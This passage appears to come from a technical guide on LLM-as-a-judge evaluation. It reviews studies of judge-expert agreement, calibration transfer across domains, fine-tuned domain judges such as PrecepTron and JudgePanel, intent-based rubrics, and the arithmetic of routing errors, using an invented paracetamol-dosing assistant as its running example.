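Results were less consistent in *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), a larger review of 134 studies. Raw agreement ranged from 0.66 to 0.96 across the 13 studies that the reviewers compared. The lowest figure came from a task with clearly defined labels, in which GPT-5.2 sorted the links between biomedical terms into four classes. In another study, Claude Opus 4.6 reached a kappa of 0.78 with human annotators when it checked medical concepts, but only 0.24 when the researchers had altered the concepts, even though the topic and the judge were the same.

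*Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs* (Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues, 2024) compared a GPT-4 judge with ten dietitians and ten clinical psychologists. The researchers wrote 25 questions for each field, had GPT-4o and GPT-3.5-turbo answer them, and asked the judge and the experts which answer was better.

| Who agreed with whom | Dietetics | Mental health |
|---|---|---|
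| Judge and experts | 64% | 60% |
| Judge told to act as an expert, and experts | 68% | 64% |
| Experts with each other | 75% | 72% |
| Judge and lay users | 80% | 80% |

A coin toss would give 50%, so the judge was a poor substitute for an expert. But the study gives little evidence about differences between the two fields. With 25 questions, four percentage points is a single question, which is also all the expert persona gained. On accuracy alone, the judge agreed with psychologists 80% of the time and with dietitians 56%, but each figure is based on only about ten questions.

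The judge agreed with lay users more than with experts. The written explanations suggest this is because it tended to treat longer, more detailed answers as clearer, while the experts often preferred something short that a client could follow. It also failed to flag advice that experts called harmful. Szymanski and colleagues suspect that training on ordinary users' preferences is responsible. The judge was GPT-4, which is long out of date, so the percentages may not hold for current models, but a team can easily repeat the comparison with its own judge.

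There is less evidence from law and finance. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) reports that automatic grades on a Polish legal qualifying exam diverged substantially from those of human examiners. On the professional tasks in *FrontierFinance* (2026), a judge without a rubric had a correlation of only 0.20 with expert grades. A detailed rubric raised the correlation to 0.62, so the judge ranked outputs much better, but it still scored them too high for its scores to be read as expert grades.

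A judge's agreement with people does not always change with the topic. *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift* (2026) had three people and a GPT-5-nano judge compare the helpfulness of answers to engineering and cooking questions. The judge agreed with individual annotators 62% to 78% of the time on engineering and 62% to 80% on cooking. The annotators agreed with each other 69% of the time on engineering and 77% on cooking, but with 60 items per topic, that difference may be due to chance.

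### Missing knowledge or divided experts

Low agreement with experts on a topic can mean that the judge lacks knowledge or that the experts disagree with each other. On complex medical reasoning, disagreement among experts explains much of the low agreement. Li, Akhtar and colleagues cite HealthBench, a test built with 262 physicians, where agreement ranged from 0.57 to 0.71 between models and physicians and from 0.57 to 0.73 between physicians. On MedHELM, another medical benchmark, agreement was 0.47 between a panel of models and clinicians, and 0.43 between clinicians. A better judge could not raise these figures much, because there is no settled expert view for it to match.

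The way a team combines expert labels can also make a judge appear to fail. In one study covered by Li, Li and colleagues, a judge agreed with at least one expert on 83% of items, but with the majority of experts on only 51%. The first standard is very easy to meet when experts disagree, because almost any verdict will match at least one of them.

In *Multi-Source Retrieval and Reasoning for Legal Sentencing Prediction* (2026), three legal experts and three models rated the same 200 sets of sentencing factors, which a smaller model had extracted from case files. Qwen3-32B came closest to the experts, with correlations near those between the experts themselves, while GPT-4o did worse. This gap must come from the models rather than from disagreement among the experts, because both models had the same cases and instructions and were compared with the same expert scores. The researchers suggest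 that GPT-4o had seen fewer Chinese legal texts in training, but they did not test this, and the models differ in other ways.

A team can separate the two causes by first looking at the answers its experts agree on. In the dosing test, the shared judge made 90 errors on 300 answers. Suppose two pharmacists had independently agreed on 240 of those answers, and 50 of the judge's errors were among the other 60. The judge would then be right on 200 of the 240 clear cases, or 83%, and most of its apparent weakness would come from answers that pharmacists dispute. If nearly all its errors were on clear cases, the judge would be missing something that pharmacists know or care about.

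Even a judge that shows good agreement on clear cases can have a gap that the labelled answers don't test. A judge from the same model family as the assistant may have learned the same outdated dose limit, and so pass the assistant's error every time. Li, Akhtar and colleagues found that 27 of the 49 studies they examined used only GPT models as judges, and that 13 involved no human experts.

### What a score means on a new topic

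Some judges return a probability that an answer is correct, and a team can fit a correction so that, for example, answers that score 0.8 are correct about 80% of the time. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, tested whether a correction fitted in one domain still works in another. They ran 1,176 of these transfers, using thirteen judges, most of them small open models, on answers from two even smaller models in eight domains, including maths, code and summaries.

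Temperature scaling, the simplest correction, has one parameter, *T*. It turns the score into log-odds, divides them by *T*, and turns the result back into a probability. With *T* = 2, a score of 0.9 becomes 0.75, a score of 0.1 becomes 0.25, and a score of 0.5 is unchanged. This makes an overconfident judge's scores less extreme. Platt scaling also stretches or shrinks the log-odds, and has a second parameter that shifts them all up or down.

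Afrin and Shihab measured the result with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the judge's probability and the truth, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Their harm rate is the share of transfers in which the corrected scores had a worse Brier score on the new domain than the raw scores did. These are the harm rates for the 448 main transfers:

| Correction | Fitted on another domain | Fitted on 16 labels from the new domain |
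|---|---|---|
| Platt scaling | 0.34 | 0.12 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.13 | 0.09 |

The paper's summary compares harm rates of 0.34 and 0.09, but these differ in both the source of the labels and the type of correction. Local labels cut the harm rate by about two thirds for Platt scaling but made little difference for temperature scaling, where the 95% intervals (0.02 to 0.26 and 0 to 0.24) overlap almost completely. Choosing temperature scaling, the simpler correction, helped about as much as having local labels. Platt scaling includes a shift, which probably ties it more closely to the share of correct answers in the domain where the team fitted it.

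Local labels seem more important for stronger judges, whose raw scores are better. With four newer open models, Platt scaling fitted on another domain did harm in 55% of transfers. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the only judge in this second comparison, it worsened the average Brier score by 0.052, while Platt scaling on 16 local labels improved the score by the same amount.

These corrections do not change how a judge ranks answers, so they cannot help a judge that confuses good answers with bad ones. On average, the main judges scored a random correct answer above a random wrong one only 61% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. That figure changed by about 12 points between domains, but test sets of 24 answers could produce changes of that size by chance, so the experiment does not settle whether rankings carry over. Temperature scaling also never moves a score across 0.5. If the invented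 assistant's judge passes everything above that point, the correction won't change any verdicts. It is useful only if the team acts on the scores themselves, for example by sending uncertain answers to a pharmacist.

### Why an accuracy gap predicts little

A team might save labels by borrowing a correction from a similar topic, but similar shares of correct answers may be a poor guide to which topic to choose. Afrin and Shihab call the difference between those shares the accuracy gap. If 80% of billing answers and 78% of dosing answers are correct, the gap is 2 percentage points, but that describes the answers rather than the judge. Across the main transfers, the gap's correlation with the change that Platt scaling made to the Brier score was 0.25, with a 95% interval from −0.09 to 0.55. When they repeated the experiment with answers from the second model, the correlation was 0.09.

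An example adapted from their proof shows why. Suppose a judge gives half of all answers a score of 0.75 and the other half 0.25. On billing, 75% of the first group and 25% of the second are correct, so the scores match the share of correct answers. On dosing, 25% of the first group and 75% of the second are correct. Half of the answers are correct on each topic, so the accuracy gap is zero even though the dosing scores are backwards.

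Using the gap does not save labels, because the team must label dosing answers to know how many are correct. Afrin and Shihab found that the judge's raw Brier score on 16 labelled answers from the new domain predicted better than the gap for both models' answers. They also devised a statistical test that uses the gap to reject a bad transfer, but even with 1,024 labels it detected only 13% of the harmful cases in simulation. The same labels are more useful for fitting a local correction.

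This study doesn't show that 16 labels are enough for expert work, because its correct labels came from simple rules, such as matching a number, running a program's tests or counting shared words. In two domains, a small language model decided the borderline cases. A pharmacist's opinion of an incomplete answer is less clear-cut than any of these. The team would also need far more than 16 held-out labels to check the corrected judge.

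### What to do about a drop on one topic

If a judge does worse on dosing than on general health, the team should collect dosing labels instead of relying on the judge's general-health figures. The lower accuracy does not yet justify building a separate dosing judge. The labels may show that pharmacists disagree with each other, in which case the rubric needs revising, or that the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same as elsewhere and only the mix of good and bad answers differs.

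If the judge does make more errors on clear cases, the team can rerun it on the labeled answers it set aside for building the judge, making one change at a time, such as allowing more reasoning or adding the correct dose and daily limit to the prompt. If the judge catches most of the bad answers it used to pass once the dose and limit are added, it was missing a reference. The team can supply one for dosing questions and keep the same model and the rest of the prompt. If the judge still passes those answers, it is worth testing a judge with its own dosing instructions, or one trained on pharmacists' grades, on new held-out answers.

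## Training a separate judge for one domain

If better instructions and a reference don't fix the dosing judge, the team can train one on pharmacists' grades. This is still uncommon in medicine. Of the 49 healthcare studies that Li, Akhtar and colleagues reviewed, 11 used supervised fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model on labelled examples.

*An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation* (Huang, Qu and colleagues, 2024) divides the work into three steps. The team first collects examples, each with a question, an answer and a grade. Next, it writes the prompt that will present them to the judge. It then trains the model on the examples, adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine its output, so that the correct grade becomes more probable. If pharmacists failed the paracetamol answer for omitting the daily maximum, training makes "fail" more likely for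 that answer and, the team hopes, for other answers with the same omission.

Adjusting every weight is expensive and leaves the team with a full copy of the model for each domain. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small add-on called an adapter. Where the base model uses a weight matrix *W*, the adapted model uses

*W* + *s* × *BA*

Here *B* has *r* columns, *A* has *r* rows, and *s* is a fixed scale. If *W* is a 5,000 × 5,000 matrix, it contains 25 million weights. With *r* = 16, *B* and *A* together contain 160,000, or 0.6% as many. A team can therefore store one base model and load a dosing or billing adapter as needed.

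### An early warning

Huang and colleagues tested four judges that other groups had trained from open models with 7 or 13 billion parameters. Each judge had done about as well as GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 on its own test set, so the researchers ran each judge on the other judges' test sets.

Prometheus's developers trained it to score one answer at a time. On its own test, its scores had a correlation of 0.86 with the reference scores, compared with 0.74 for GPT-4. When it had to choose the better of two answers on another judge's test, it was right 25% of the time. Scoring each answer separately and comparing the scores raised this to 54%, while GPT-4 reached 84%. GPT-4 had supplied the labels for that test, which gave it an advantage, but it also beat all four judges on the two test sets that people had labelled.

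On pairs where the wrong answer was longer or more fluent, the trained judges chose correctly only 17% to 47% of the time, which is worse than chance, while GPT-4 chose correctly 64% to 77% of the time. Changing the instructions often made little difference. Auto-J, another of the four, detected false statements about as well with its original general prompt as with one written for that purpose. On safety, however, a specific prompt raised its accuracy from 72% to 87%.

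Huang and colleagues concluded that fine-tuning had turned the judges into classifiers for a single task. To check this, they trained DeBERTa, a text model about twenty times smaller, on the same data. DeBERTa scored 81.3% on one judge's test, compared with 82.4% for the judge itself. It did much worse on Auto-J's test, possibly because many of the examples were too long for it.

These judges used base models from 2023, and the main comparisons were with GPT-4 rather than with the same models before training, so some of their weakness may have come from the base models. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026), which tested judges on finding the step where an AI agent went wrong, does include a model before fine-tuning. The fine-tuned judges found the step in at least 310 of 311 held-out records, but their accuracy fell by 31 to 99 percentage points when the agent's task continued for longer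 with the error unchanged. An 8-billion-parameter model lost only 4.5 points before fine-tuning, although it started out right only about half the time.

The training method may affect how well a judge handles a new format. *Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning for Enhanced Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) took judges trained to give yes-or-no verdicts on single images and had them choose between two images. The judge trained to imitate examples did much worse on the new format. One trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards good verdicts, did better.

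### JudgePanel

In *JudgePanel*, Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a general judge before specialising it. They had several models discuss which of two chatbot answers was better, trained a 14-billion-parameter model on about 8,500 of these discussions, and improved it with reinforcement learning. To specialise it, they then trained a LoRA adapter for each of four benchmarks.

The examples for each adapter came from datasets related to the benchmark but separate from it. Some datasets had only correct answers, so a larger model wrote incorrect ones to pair with them. The panel of models discussed each pair. For each benchmark, the researchers kept 200 to 500 discussions that had reached the right verdict. Training an adapter took about five minutes on eight high-end GPUs.

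The adapters raised accuracy from 74.5% to 77.9% on JudgeBench, from 91.3% to 93.3% on RewardBench, and by about 2.5 and 1 points on the other two benchmarks. The JudgeBench gain is about 22 of its 620 pairs. JudgeBench mixes general knowledge, reasoning, maths and code, so its adapter specialises the judge in a kind of test more than in a subject such as pharmacy.

Qian and colleagues report each adapted judge only on the benchmark it was adapted for, so the JudgeBench adapter could have made the judge worse at everything else without these results revealing it. The other judges in the comparison were open models with up to 70 billion parameters, so the study doesn't show whether JudgePanel beats the strongest general models.

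A dosing team that copied the method would discard every answer on which the panel disagreed with the pharmacists, and a new judge probably has the most to learn from those answers. The team could keep them by training on the pharmacists' grades alone, but that may work less well. In the first stage of JudgePanel's training, using verdicts alone gave 76.3% on one benchmark, while using full discussions gave 83.8%.

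### Trained judges against general models

Few studies compare a domain-trained judge with a recent general model using the same rubric and expert labels. Two studies from 2026 do, both in medicine.

Buckley, Kanjee and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI*, trained a separate adapter for each rubric on physicians' scores, using the open model Qwen3-32B. The training answers came from 2 to 46 cases per task. They called the result PrecepTron and tested it on other cases, alongside GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The table gives the share of scores close to the physicians', with kappa in brackets. This version of kappa penalises large disagreements more than small ones.

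| Task | Qwen3-32B before training | PrecepTron | Best general model | Physicians with each other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnoses for published cases | 82% (0.55) | 92% (0.71) | GPT-5, 87% (0.65) | 92% (0.68) |
| Diagnostic reasoning | 46% (0.62) | 61% (0.80) | Gemini, 68% (0.80) | 67% (0.92) |
| Treatment decisions | 72% (0.75) | 80% (0.78) | Claude, 84% (0.88) | 95% (0.90) |
| Consultation notes | 76% (0.54) | 81% (0.80) | Claude, 82% (0.81) | 77% (0.83) |
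| Emergency diagnoses | 87% (0.68) | 91% (0.60) | Claude, 91% (0.77) | 88% (0.66) |

Training clearly helped the small model, but the best general model matched or beat it on four of the five tasks. However, it is hard to know which general model to use. Claude was the best on three tasks but agreed with physicians on only 28% of the diagnostic reasoning answers. Average agreement across the five tasks was 81% for PrecepTron, 79% for Gemini, 72% for Claude and 70% for GPT-5. Gemini and PrecepTron had almost the same average kappa, at 0.75 and 0.74.

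The comparison also favours PrecepTron because the general models received only the rubric and none of the physicians' scores. Buckley and colleagues tried adding five scored examples to the prompt, but only with the untrained Qwen model, whose agreement on consultation notes fell from 76% to 67%. A stronger model might make better use of the examples.

Physicians gave mostly high scores, so the researchers repeated examples with the rarer low and middle scores during training, and a dosing team would need to do the same. Without this repetition, agreement on consultation notes hardly changed, but kappa fell from 0.72 to 0.51 because the judge gave the most common scores too often.

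The second study, *ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026), trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 52,000 physician decisions on whether an answer met a criterion. On 82,500 further decisions, the trained judge had a macro-F1 (the average of the F1 scores for met and unmet criteria) of 0.826, compared with 0.777 for the same model before training and 0.759 for GPT-5.1. GPT-5.1 was too strict, marking 37% of criteria as met, while two groups of physicians marked 51% and 54%.

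The test answers came from AI models that the judge had not seen in training, but they seem to have covered the same 250 cases and criteria as the training data. This probably makes the trained judge look better than it would on new cases. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, found that nearly all their trained judges did better on new answers to questions from their training data than on answers to new questions. Zheng and colleagues kept GPT-5.1 as their main judge, partly because it had not been trained on the benchmark's labels.

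Trained judges have a larger advantage on a much narrower task. In *Topic-Specific Classifiers are Better Relevance Judges than Prompted LLMs*, Gienapp, Potthast and colleagues (2025) trained a separate adapter for each search query to judge which documents were relevant. With 64 to 256 labels per query, the adapters' agreement with the human labels (Krippendorff's alpha) was 0.81 to 0.88, compared with 0.32 to 0.58 for five general models, including GPT-4o. Each adapter deliberately imitates one person's idea of relevance for one query, and Gienapp and colleagues say that using it on any other query is invalid. A judge for dosing would have to handle far more varied questions.

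None of these studies shows that a separate adapter for each domain beats one adapter trained on all the labels together. *AutoAdapt* (2026) compared the two for models that answer questions rather than judge answers, and found that they performed about equally well. A team with expert labels for several topics should therefore also try training one shared judge.

### Why a trained judge falls behind

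A trained judge keeps the same base model while general models improve. A team with a prompted judge can switch to a better model and reuse its prompt, but an adapter works only with the base model it was trained on, so each new base needs a new adapter. *Towards Better Legal Reasoning LLMs* (2026) found that, among models that answer legal questions, specialised models built on outdated bases did poorly, while modern general models did reasonably well. Specialist training could still help, since the researchers' own model scored 0.689 on a measure of legal knowledge, against 0.644 for Gemini 3 Pro, the best general model.

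A newer general model is not always a better judge. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026), specialists ranked AI tools' answers to doctors' questions, and then GPT-5.5 and other models did the same. GPT-5.5's rankings had an average correlation of −0.20 with the specialists', partly because it favoured its own answers. Before switching to a new model, the team should test it on their expert labels.

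The answers being judged change too. Singh and colleagues trained judges on maths answers from older, weaker models, and every judge did worse on answers from newer, stronger models. Judges trained on the newer answers mostly did worse on the older ones, so the drop was not just because the newer answers were harder to judge. Retraining on the newer answers improved accuracy by up to 7.6 points. For two of the three judges, continuing to train the old judge on newer answers worked about as well as training a new one from scratch.

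### When training still pays

Training a separate judge makes most sense when there are many answers to grade. *Our Own Jev* (2026) describes a company's judge for coding sessions that reads the session once and picks from a fixed list of options, while an ordinary LLM judge generates its answer token by token. A team can also use a cheaper trained judge and send the answers it is least confident about to a general model. When Huang and colleagues sent the least confident half to GPT-4, average accuracy rose from 69.7% to 77.5%. Using GPT-4 for every answer gave 78.9% at twice the API cost.

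The criteria also need to be stable, because a trained judge may need new grades and another round of training to handle a new requirement that would add only one line to a prompted judge's rubric.

Privacy can rule out a judge run by an outside company, however accurate it is. Buckley and colleagues could not send the text of their emergency cases to outside companies, but PrecepTron runs on a single GPU with 80 GB of memory, which a hospital can own. An open model without domain training would be just as private, so the team should check that the trained judge performs better.

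For a new task, Buckley and colleagues suggest starting with 50 to 100 scored answers that range from poor to good. The dosing team should then compare the trained judge with a current general model on the held-out answers, and give the general model the same rubric, the correct doses and a few graded examples. The test should also include questions that are not about dosing, because a router will sometimes send those to the dosing judge.

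## Splitting by user intent, and sending each item to the right judge

A judge built for dosing still has to grade very different answers, because people write about doses for different reasons. The parent of the 16 kg four-year-old might send the invented assistant any of these messages:

| Message | Intent | A good answer |
|---|---|---|
| What is the paracetamol dose per kilogram for children? | A fact | Gives the dose, the interval and the daily maximum in a line or two |
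| Write a note telling the nursery about his last dose. | A draft | Uses the amount and time the parent gave, invents nothing and is ready to send |
| I gave him his second dose an hour early and I feel awful. | Emotional support | Asks how much he has had today, says when to get medical help and calms the parent |

"15 mg per kilogram, every four to six hours, at most four times a day" is a good answer to the request for a fact. It is just as accurate for the parent who feels awful, but it gives them almost no help. A judge that only checks doses would pass it in both cases. *Evaluating 5W3H Structured Prompting for Intent Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (2026) describes a similar case, in which an essay on molecular genetics could get full marks from a generic judge even though the user wanted to apply the ideas to IT systems.

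Accuracy matters for all three messages, since a nursery note with the wrong dose is dangerous however well it reads. The criteria for intent therefore supplement the dosing checklist.

### Making and checking the categories

Most teams can start from published categories. In *A User-Centric Multi-Intent Benchmark for Evaluating Large Language Models*, Wang, Mo and colleagues (2024) drew six from earlier research: factual questions, professional problems, help with text, advice, creativity and leisure. They then asked 712 people in 23 countries to submit real chatbot conversations and say what they had wanted from each. Participants could write in their own intent, but nobody proposed a usable new one. The list therefore probably covers most uses, but this result doesn't show that two people would put the same message in the same category.

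*Understanding User Experience in Large Language Model Interactions* (2024) also began with a published list, but three annotators tried it on ChatGPT logs and revised it before a survey of 411 users. A much coarser scheme may be enough. A United Nations University article describes one that sorts ChatGPT messages into three classes: asking (49%), doing (40%) and expressing (11%). Each of the three paracetamol messages would fall into a different class.

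A model can also draft the categories from logs. Counts, Chen and colleagues (2026) did this in *AI in the Enterprise* with public ChatGPT conversations, then merged those categories with a list from product managers to suit Microsoft's workplace assistant. GPT-4.1-mini assigned each message to a broad intent and then to a narrower one. Its input included up to three other messages from the same conversation, because the intent of a request such as "give me 10 more" is unclear on its own. About 8% of messages were still labeled ambiguous or other.

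The mix of intents can change quickly. Between June and September 2025, Counts and colleagues saw requests for information fall from 38% to 33% of messages, while requests to improve a text rose from under 22% to 28.5%. A team that weights its judge's results by intent would need to update the weights every few months.

Before building any judge, the team should check that people agree on the categories. *AI Persona, Service Consumption, and User Intent Entropy* (2026) describes a good way to do this. Two research assistants independently sorted 1,600 chatbot sessions without seeing the model's labels, and a discussion or a third reviewer settled their disagreements. The kappa between the assistants was 0.842, and the model matched the settled label 83.9% of the time. Its recall, the share of a category's sessions that it found, ranged from 77% to 92%. Its precision, the share of the sessions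 it put in a category that belonged there, ranged from 72% to 91%. Most errors were on messages that were brief or ambiguous, or that had more than one intent.

The recall figures may be too high for rare intents. The researchers sampled the same number of sessions from each category so that all were represented. The sample therefore had a smaller share of common sessions than normal traffic does, which made rare ones less likely to be overlooked. A team should therefore also label a random sample of its traffic.

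Agreement is much lower when the intent is a free description instead of a category. In *Paved with True Intents* (2026), a model rated generated descriptions of users' intents as good, decent or bad matches for descriptions written by a person. On 100 comparisons, its kappa was 0.43 with a domain expert and 0.24 with a second person. Agreement between the model and people was weakest on what counted as "decent".

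A team can also set a minimum level of agreement in advance. *Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them* (2026), which sorts the failures of AI agents rather than user intents, accepts a set of categories only if the average kappa on new items reaches 0.75. Its annotators are language models, so a better test for the dosing team would be to have two people label the same 200 messages. If they can't agree whether messages like "Is 5 ml OK?" are requests for a fact or for advice, a router has no reliable labels to learn from, and the team should merge the two categories.

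### Do criteria for each intent improve a judge?

Wang, Mo and colleagues gave GPT-4 the user's intent and five criteria chosen for that intent. The criteria included fairness and responsibility for advice, and engagement for leisure. The judge compared each answer with a reference answer worth 8 points, scored it on the five criteria, and then gave it an overall score out of 10.

They report correlations of 0.95 and 0.94 with human opinion, but neither figure shows how often the judge was right about a single answer. The 0.95 compares average scores with average user satisfaction across the six intents, so it rests on six points. It shows that the judge gave lower scores for the kinds of request where people were less satisfied with chatbots. The 0.94 compares the overall ranking of ten models with a ranking from five annotators. They also didn't compare the judge with one that used shared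 criteria, so the correlations don't show whether criteria by intent work better.

The six categories also share many criteria. Factuality and user satisfaction appear in all six lists, and factual questions and professional problems have the same five criteria in a different order. A team that copied this scheme would need at most five rubrics.

Research on estimating user satisfaction comes closer to a test. Lin, Neville and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable User Satisfaction Estimation for Conversational Systems with Large Language Models*, developed SPUR, a method that learns a rubric from users' feedback. GPT-4 reads conversations that users have marked with a thumbs up or down and lists up to three reasons for each rating. It then condenses the reasons, batch by batch, into ten signs of satisfaction and ten of dissatisfaction. To grade a new conversation, GPT-4 checks whether each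 sign is present and, if so, scores its effect from 1 to 10. The final score is the satisfaction total minus the dissatisfaction total.

With about 400 labelled conversations from Microsoft's Bing Copilot, SPUR reached an F1 score of 75.4, compared with 68.3 for GPT-4 without a rubric. Lin and colleagues then applied the Copilot rubric to three sets of conversations with task-oriented systems. Rubrics learned from each set improved F1 by 9% to 21% over the Copilot rubric. The largest gain was on a booking chatbot, where eight of the rubric's ten signs of dissatisfaction were new. Copilot's users were often unhappy about inaccurate information, while the booking chatbot's users disliked having to search themselves or accept an option they hadn't wanted.

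This shows that a borrowed rubric can miss a lot, but the researchers split by system, and the systems differed in topic and users as well as intent. The satisfaction labels also came from users in one case and from annotators in the others. The researchers didn't try one rubric learned from all the systems together, which is what a shared judge would have. For dosing, satisfaction is a poor substitute for an expert label, because a parent who gets a confident but wrong dose may well click thumbs up.

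Even within one intent, people want different things. *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) used 6,474 chatbot answers from Chinese conversations about planning trips, gifts, recipes and learning. The 90 users rated the answers themselves. All the judges below used the small model Qwen3-8B.

| Judge | Correlation with users' ratings | F1 for finding dissatisfied users |
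|---|---|---|
| No rubric or examples | 0.19 | 0.17 |
| Task rubric | 0.16 | 0.26 |
| SPUR-style rubric | 0.13 | 0.30 |
| Summary of the user's past ratings and preferences | 0.36 | 0.37 |

The rubrics made the judge better at finding dissatisfied users but worse at matching the ratings overall. Information about the user helped with both. Part of that gain came from learning how generous each person's ratings were, which would not help a judge that has to match a pharmacist's judgments.

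None of these studies compares a shared judge with separate judges for each intent on the same expert-graded answers. The case for splitting by intent is therefore based mostly on examples like the paracetamol messages. It is a good argument, but we can't tell from it how large the gain would be.

### One sentence for each category

The closest thing to a measured gain comes from a study of task categories. *An Empirical Investigation of Practical LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques on RewardBench 2* (Lail, April 2026) tested whether a shared judge improves when its prompt includes one extra sentence for the item's category. RewardBench 2 tests judges on questions with four answers each, one of them correct. The judge, GPT-5.4 with reasoning turned off, scored each answer from 1 to 10. It got a question right only if it scored the correct answer strictly higher than the other three.

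The 1,753 questions fell into five categories: factuality, focus, maths, precise instruction-following and safety. For maths, the extra sentence told the judge to focus on whether the reasoning was valid, the steps correct and the final answer accurate. Lail fixed all five sentences before running the experiment, so he could not pick wordings that happened to score well. He compared adding these sentences with averaging eight scores for each answer, showing the judge an example it had already scored, and combinations of these.

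| Technique | Accuracy | Cost relative to the basic judge |
|---|---|---|
| Basic prompt | 71.7% | 1.0 |
| Category sentence | 74.7% | 1.1 |
| Scored example of a bad answer | 73.8% | 1.5 |
| Average of eight scores | 81.5% | 5.0 |
| Category sentence and eight scores | 83.6% | 5.3 |
| Category sentence, scored example and eight scores | 82.6% | 6.8 |
| Smaller model, eight scores | 79.2% | 1.2 |
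| Smaller model, category sentence and eight scores | 81.5% | 1.2 |

The category sentence added 3.0 percentage points to a single score and 2.1 points to the average of eight, at almost no cost. Averaging added far more. Much of that gain probably came from breaking ties, which fell from 353 to 77, so a team whose judge returns pass or fail shouldn't expect the same benefit. Lail also used the smaller model's uncertainty to decide how often to call the larger one. This reached 74.9% at 1.6 times the basic cost, which was worse and more expensive than averaging eight scores from the smaller model.

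The gain from the category sentence was uneven. Maths rose from 61.2% to 73.2% and accounted for about two fifths of the overall improvement, although only a tenth of the questions were maths. Safety rose by 3.3 points, focus by 2.2 and factuality by 1.5, while precise instruction-following fell by 1.9. Even the 12-point gain in maths is uncertain, because there were only 183 maths questions and the 95% intervals overlap slightly.

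It is also unclear why the sentence helped. The categories reflect what RewardBench 2 tests, so the sentence partly gives the judge the criteria behind the answer key. Lail did not try a sentence from the wrong category, which would have shown how much depended on the match. He did try this with the scored examples, and a good answer from another category helped as much as one from the same category (72.4% in both cases).

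Categories like "focus" and "factuality" are closer to quality dimensions than to user intents, and a parent's question about a dose could belong to either. Still, the experiment suggests that the dosing team could write one sentence for each intent, add the right one to the shared prompt, and see whether agreement with experts improves on its held-out answers. This requires no new judges and is far less work than writing a rubric for every question.

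Lail's judge always received the right sentence, because the benchmark lists each question's category. A real assistant's messages arrive without one.

### What routing errors cost

The team has to know the user's intent before it calls the judge. Sometimes the product supplies it, for example if users press a "write a message" button. Otherwise a router has to infer it. A router for judges runs after the conversation, so unlike a router that chooses which model should answer, it can use the reply and anything the user wrote next.

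Suppose the team keeps its shared judge for most messages and adds a narrow judge for emotional support. The router can make two kinds of error. If it misses an emotional-support message, the shared judge grades it as before, and the team loses only the improvement it hoped for. If it sends some other message to the narrow judge, the verdict may be worse than the one the team already had. The overall change in agreement with experts is:

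net gain = share × recall × gain − (1 − share) × false-positive rate × loss

Here the share is the proportion of all messages that belong to the slice, and recall is the proportion of those that the router sends to the narrow judge. The false-positive rate is the proportion of other messages that it sends there. The gain is how many percentage points better the narrow judge is on messages in the slice, and the loss is how many points worse it is on other messages.

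If the slice is 10% of traffic, recall is 90% and the gain is 10 points, the correctly routed messages add 0.10 × 0.90 × 10, or 0.9 points. If the false-positive rate is 3% and the loss is 15 points, the wrongly routed messages subtract 0.90 × 0.03 × 15, or about 0.4 points. The net gain is about 0.5 points, half of what a perfect router would give. The split breaks even at a false-positive rate of 0.9 / (0.90 × 15), or 6.7%.

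The result changes quickly with the size of the slice and the caution of the router. These cases keep the 10-point gain and the 15-point loss:

| Share of traffic | Recall | False-positive rate | Net gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 3% | 0.50 |
| 10% | 90% | 6.7% | 0 |
| 10% | 70% | 1% | 0.57 |
| 2% | 90% | 3% | −0.26 |

A cautious router that finds only 70% of the slice does slightly better than one that finds 90%, because it makes fewer false positives. The team can get this effect by sending a message to the narrow judge only when the router is confident, and sending the rest to a shared judge. Without a shared judge, every message has to go to one of several narrow judges, so each miss for one judge is a false positive for another.

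If the slice is 2% of messages, a router with the same error rates makes the overall result worse. There are 49 other messages for each one in the slice, so with a false-positive rate of 3%, the router sends the narrow judge more messages from outside the slice than from inside it.

The narrow judge gives a net gain when the router's precision is above loss / (gain + loss), whatever the share or the recall. With a gain of 10 points and a loss of 15, the threshold is 60%, which the intent classifier in *AI Persona, Service Consumption, and User Intent Entropy* exceeded in every category. If the gain were only 3 points, about what Lail's category sentence achieved, and the loss stayed at 15, the threshold would be 83%, and that classifier would fall short in at least one category. An unsuitable extra sentence probably does less harm than an unsuitable judge, though, so the loss might be smaller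 too.

Routers mostly fail on messages that are vague or have two intents, such as one where a parent asks for both the dose and a note to the nursery. The narrow judge may do less harm than usual on these messages, but also less good, so the team shouldn't measure the gain and loss on clear examples. The safest test is to run the router and both judges together on held-out answers, with the router's mistakes left in, and compare the result with the shared judge alone.

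That test needs many messages from outside the slice. With 100, a measured false-positive rate of 3% has a margin of error of more than three points, so the true rate could be close to break-even. With 900, the margin is about one point. Intent labels cost less than a pharmacist's grades, so the team can usually afford to label that many.

### Should different judges use different models?

A router can also pick the model for each item, for example by sending dosing answers to one company's model and emotional support to another's, but this helps only if the models have different strengths. Wang, White and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic LLM Routers are Often Misguided*, found little sign of such differences among models that answer questions.

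The researchers tested six commercial routers in 14 settings on 800 questions from eight categories, including coding, maths, office work and tool use. As a baseline, they picked at random between two well-chosen models, Gemini 3.7 Flash and Opus 5, in proportions that cost the same as the router. No router beat this baseline, and some were more than ten points worse. One router chooses a model by the question's category. Even after being fitted to the researchers' own training data, it finished 1.0 point below the baseline, a difference small enough to be chance.

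To look for specialisation directly, Wang, White and colleagues described each of 26 models by a single ability, θ, and each question by a single difficulty, *d*. The chance of a correct answer depends only on θ − *d*:

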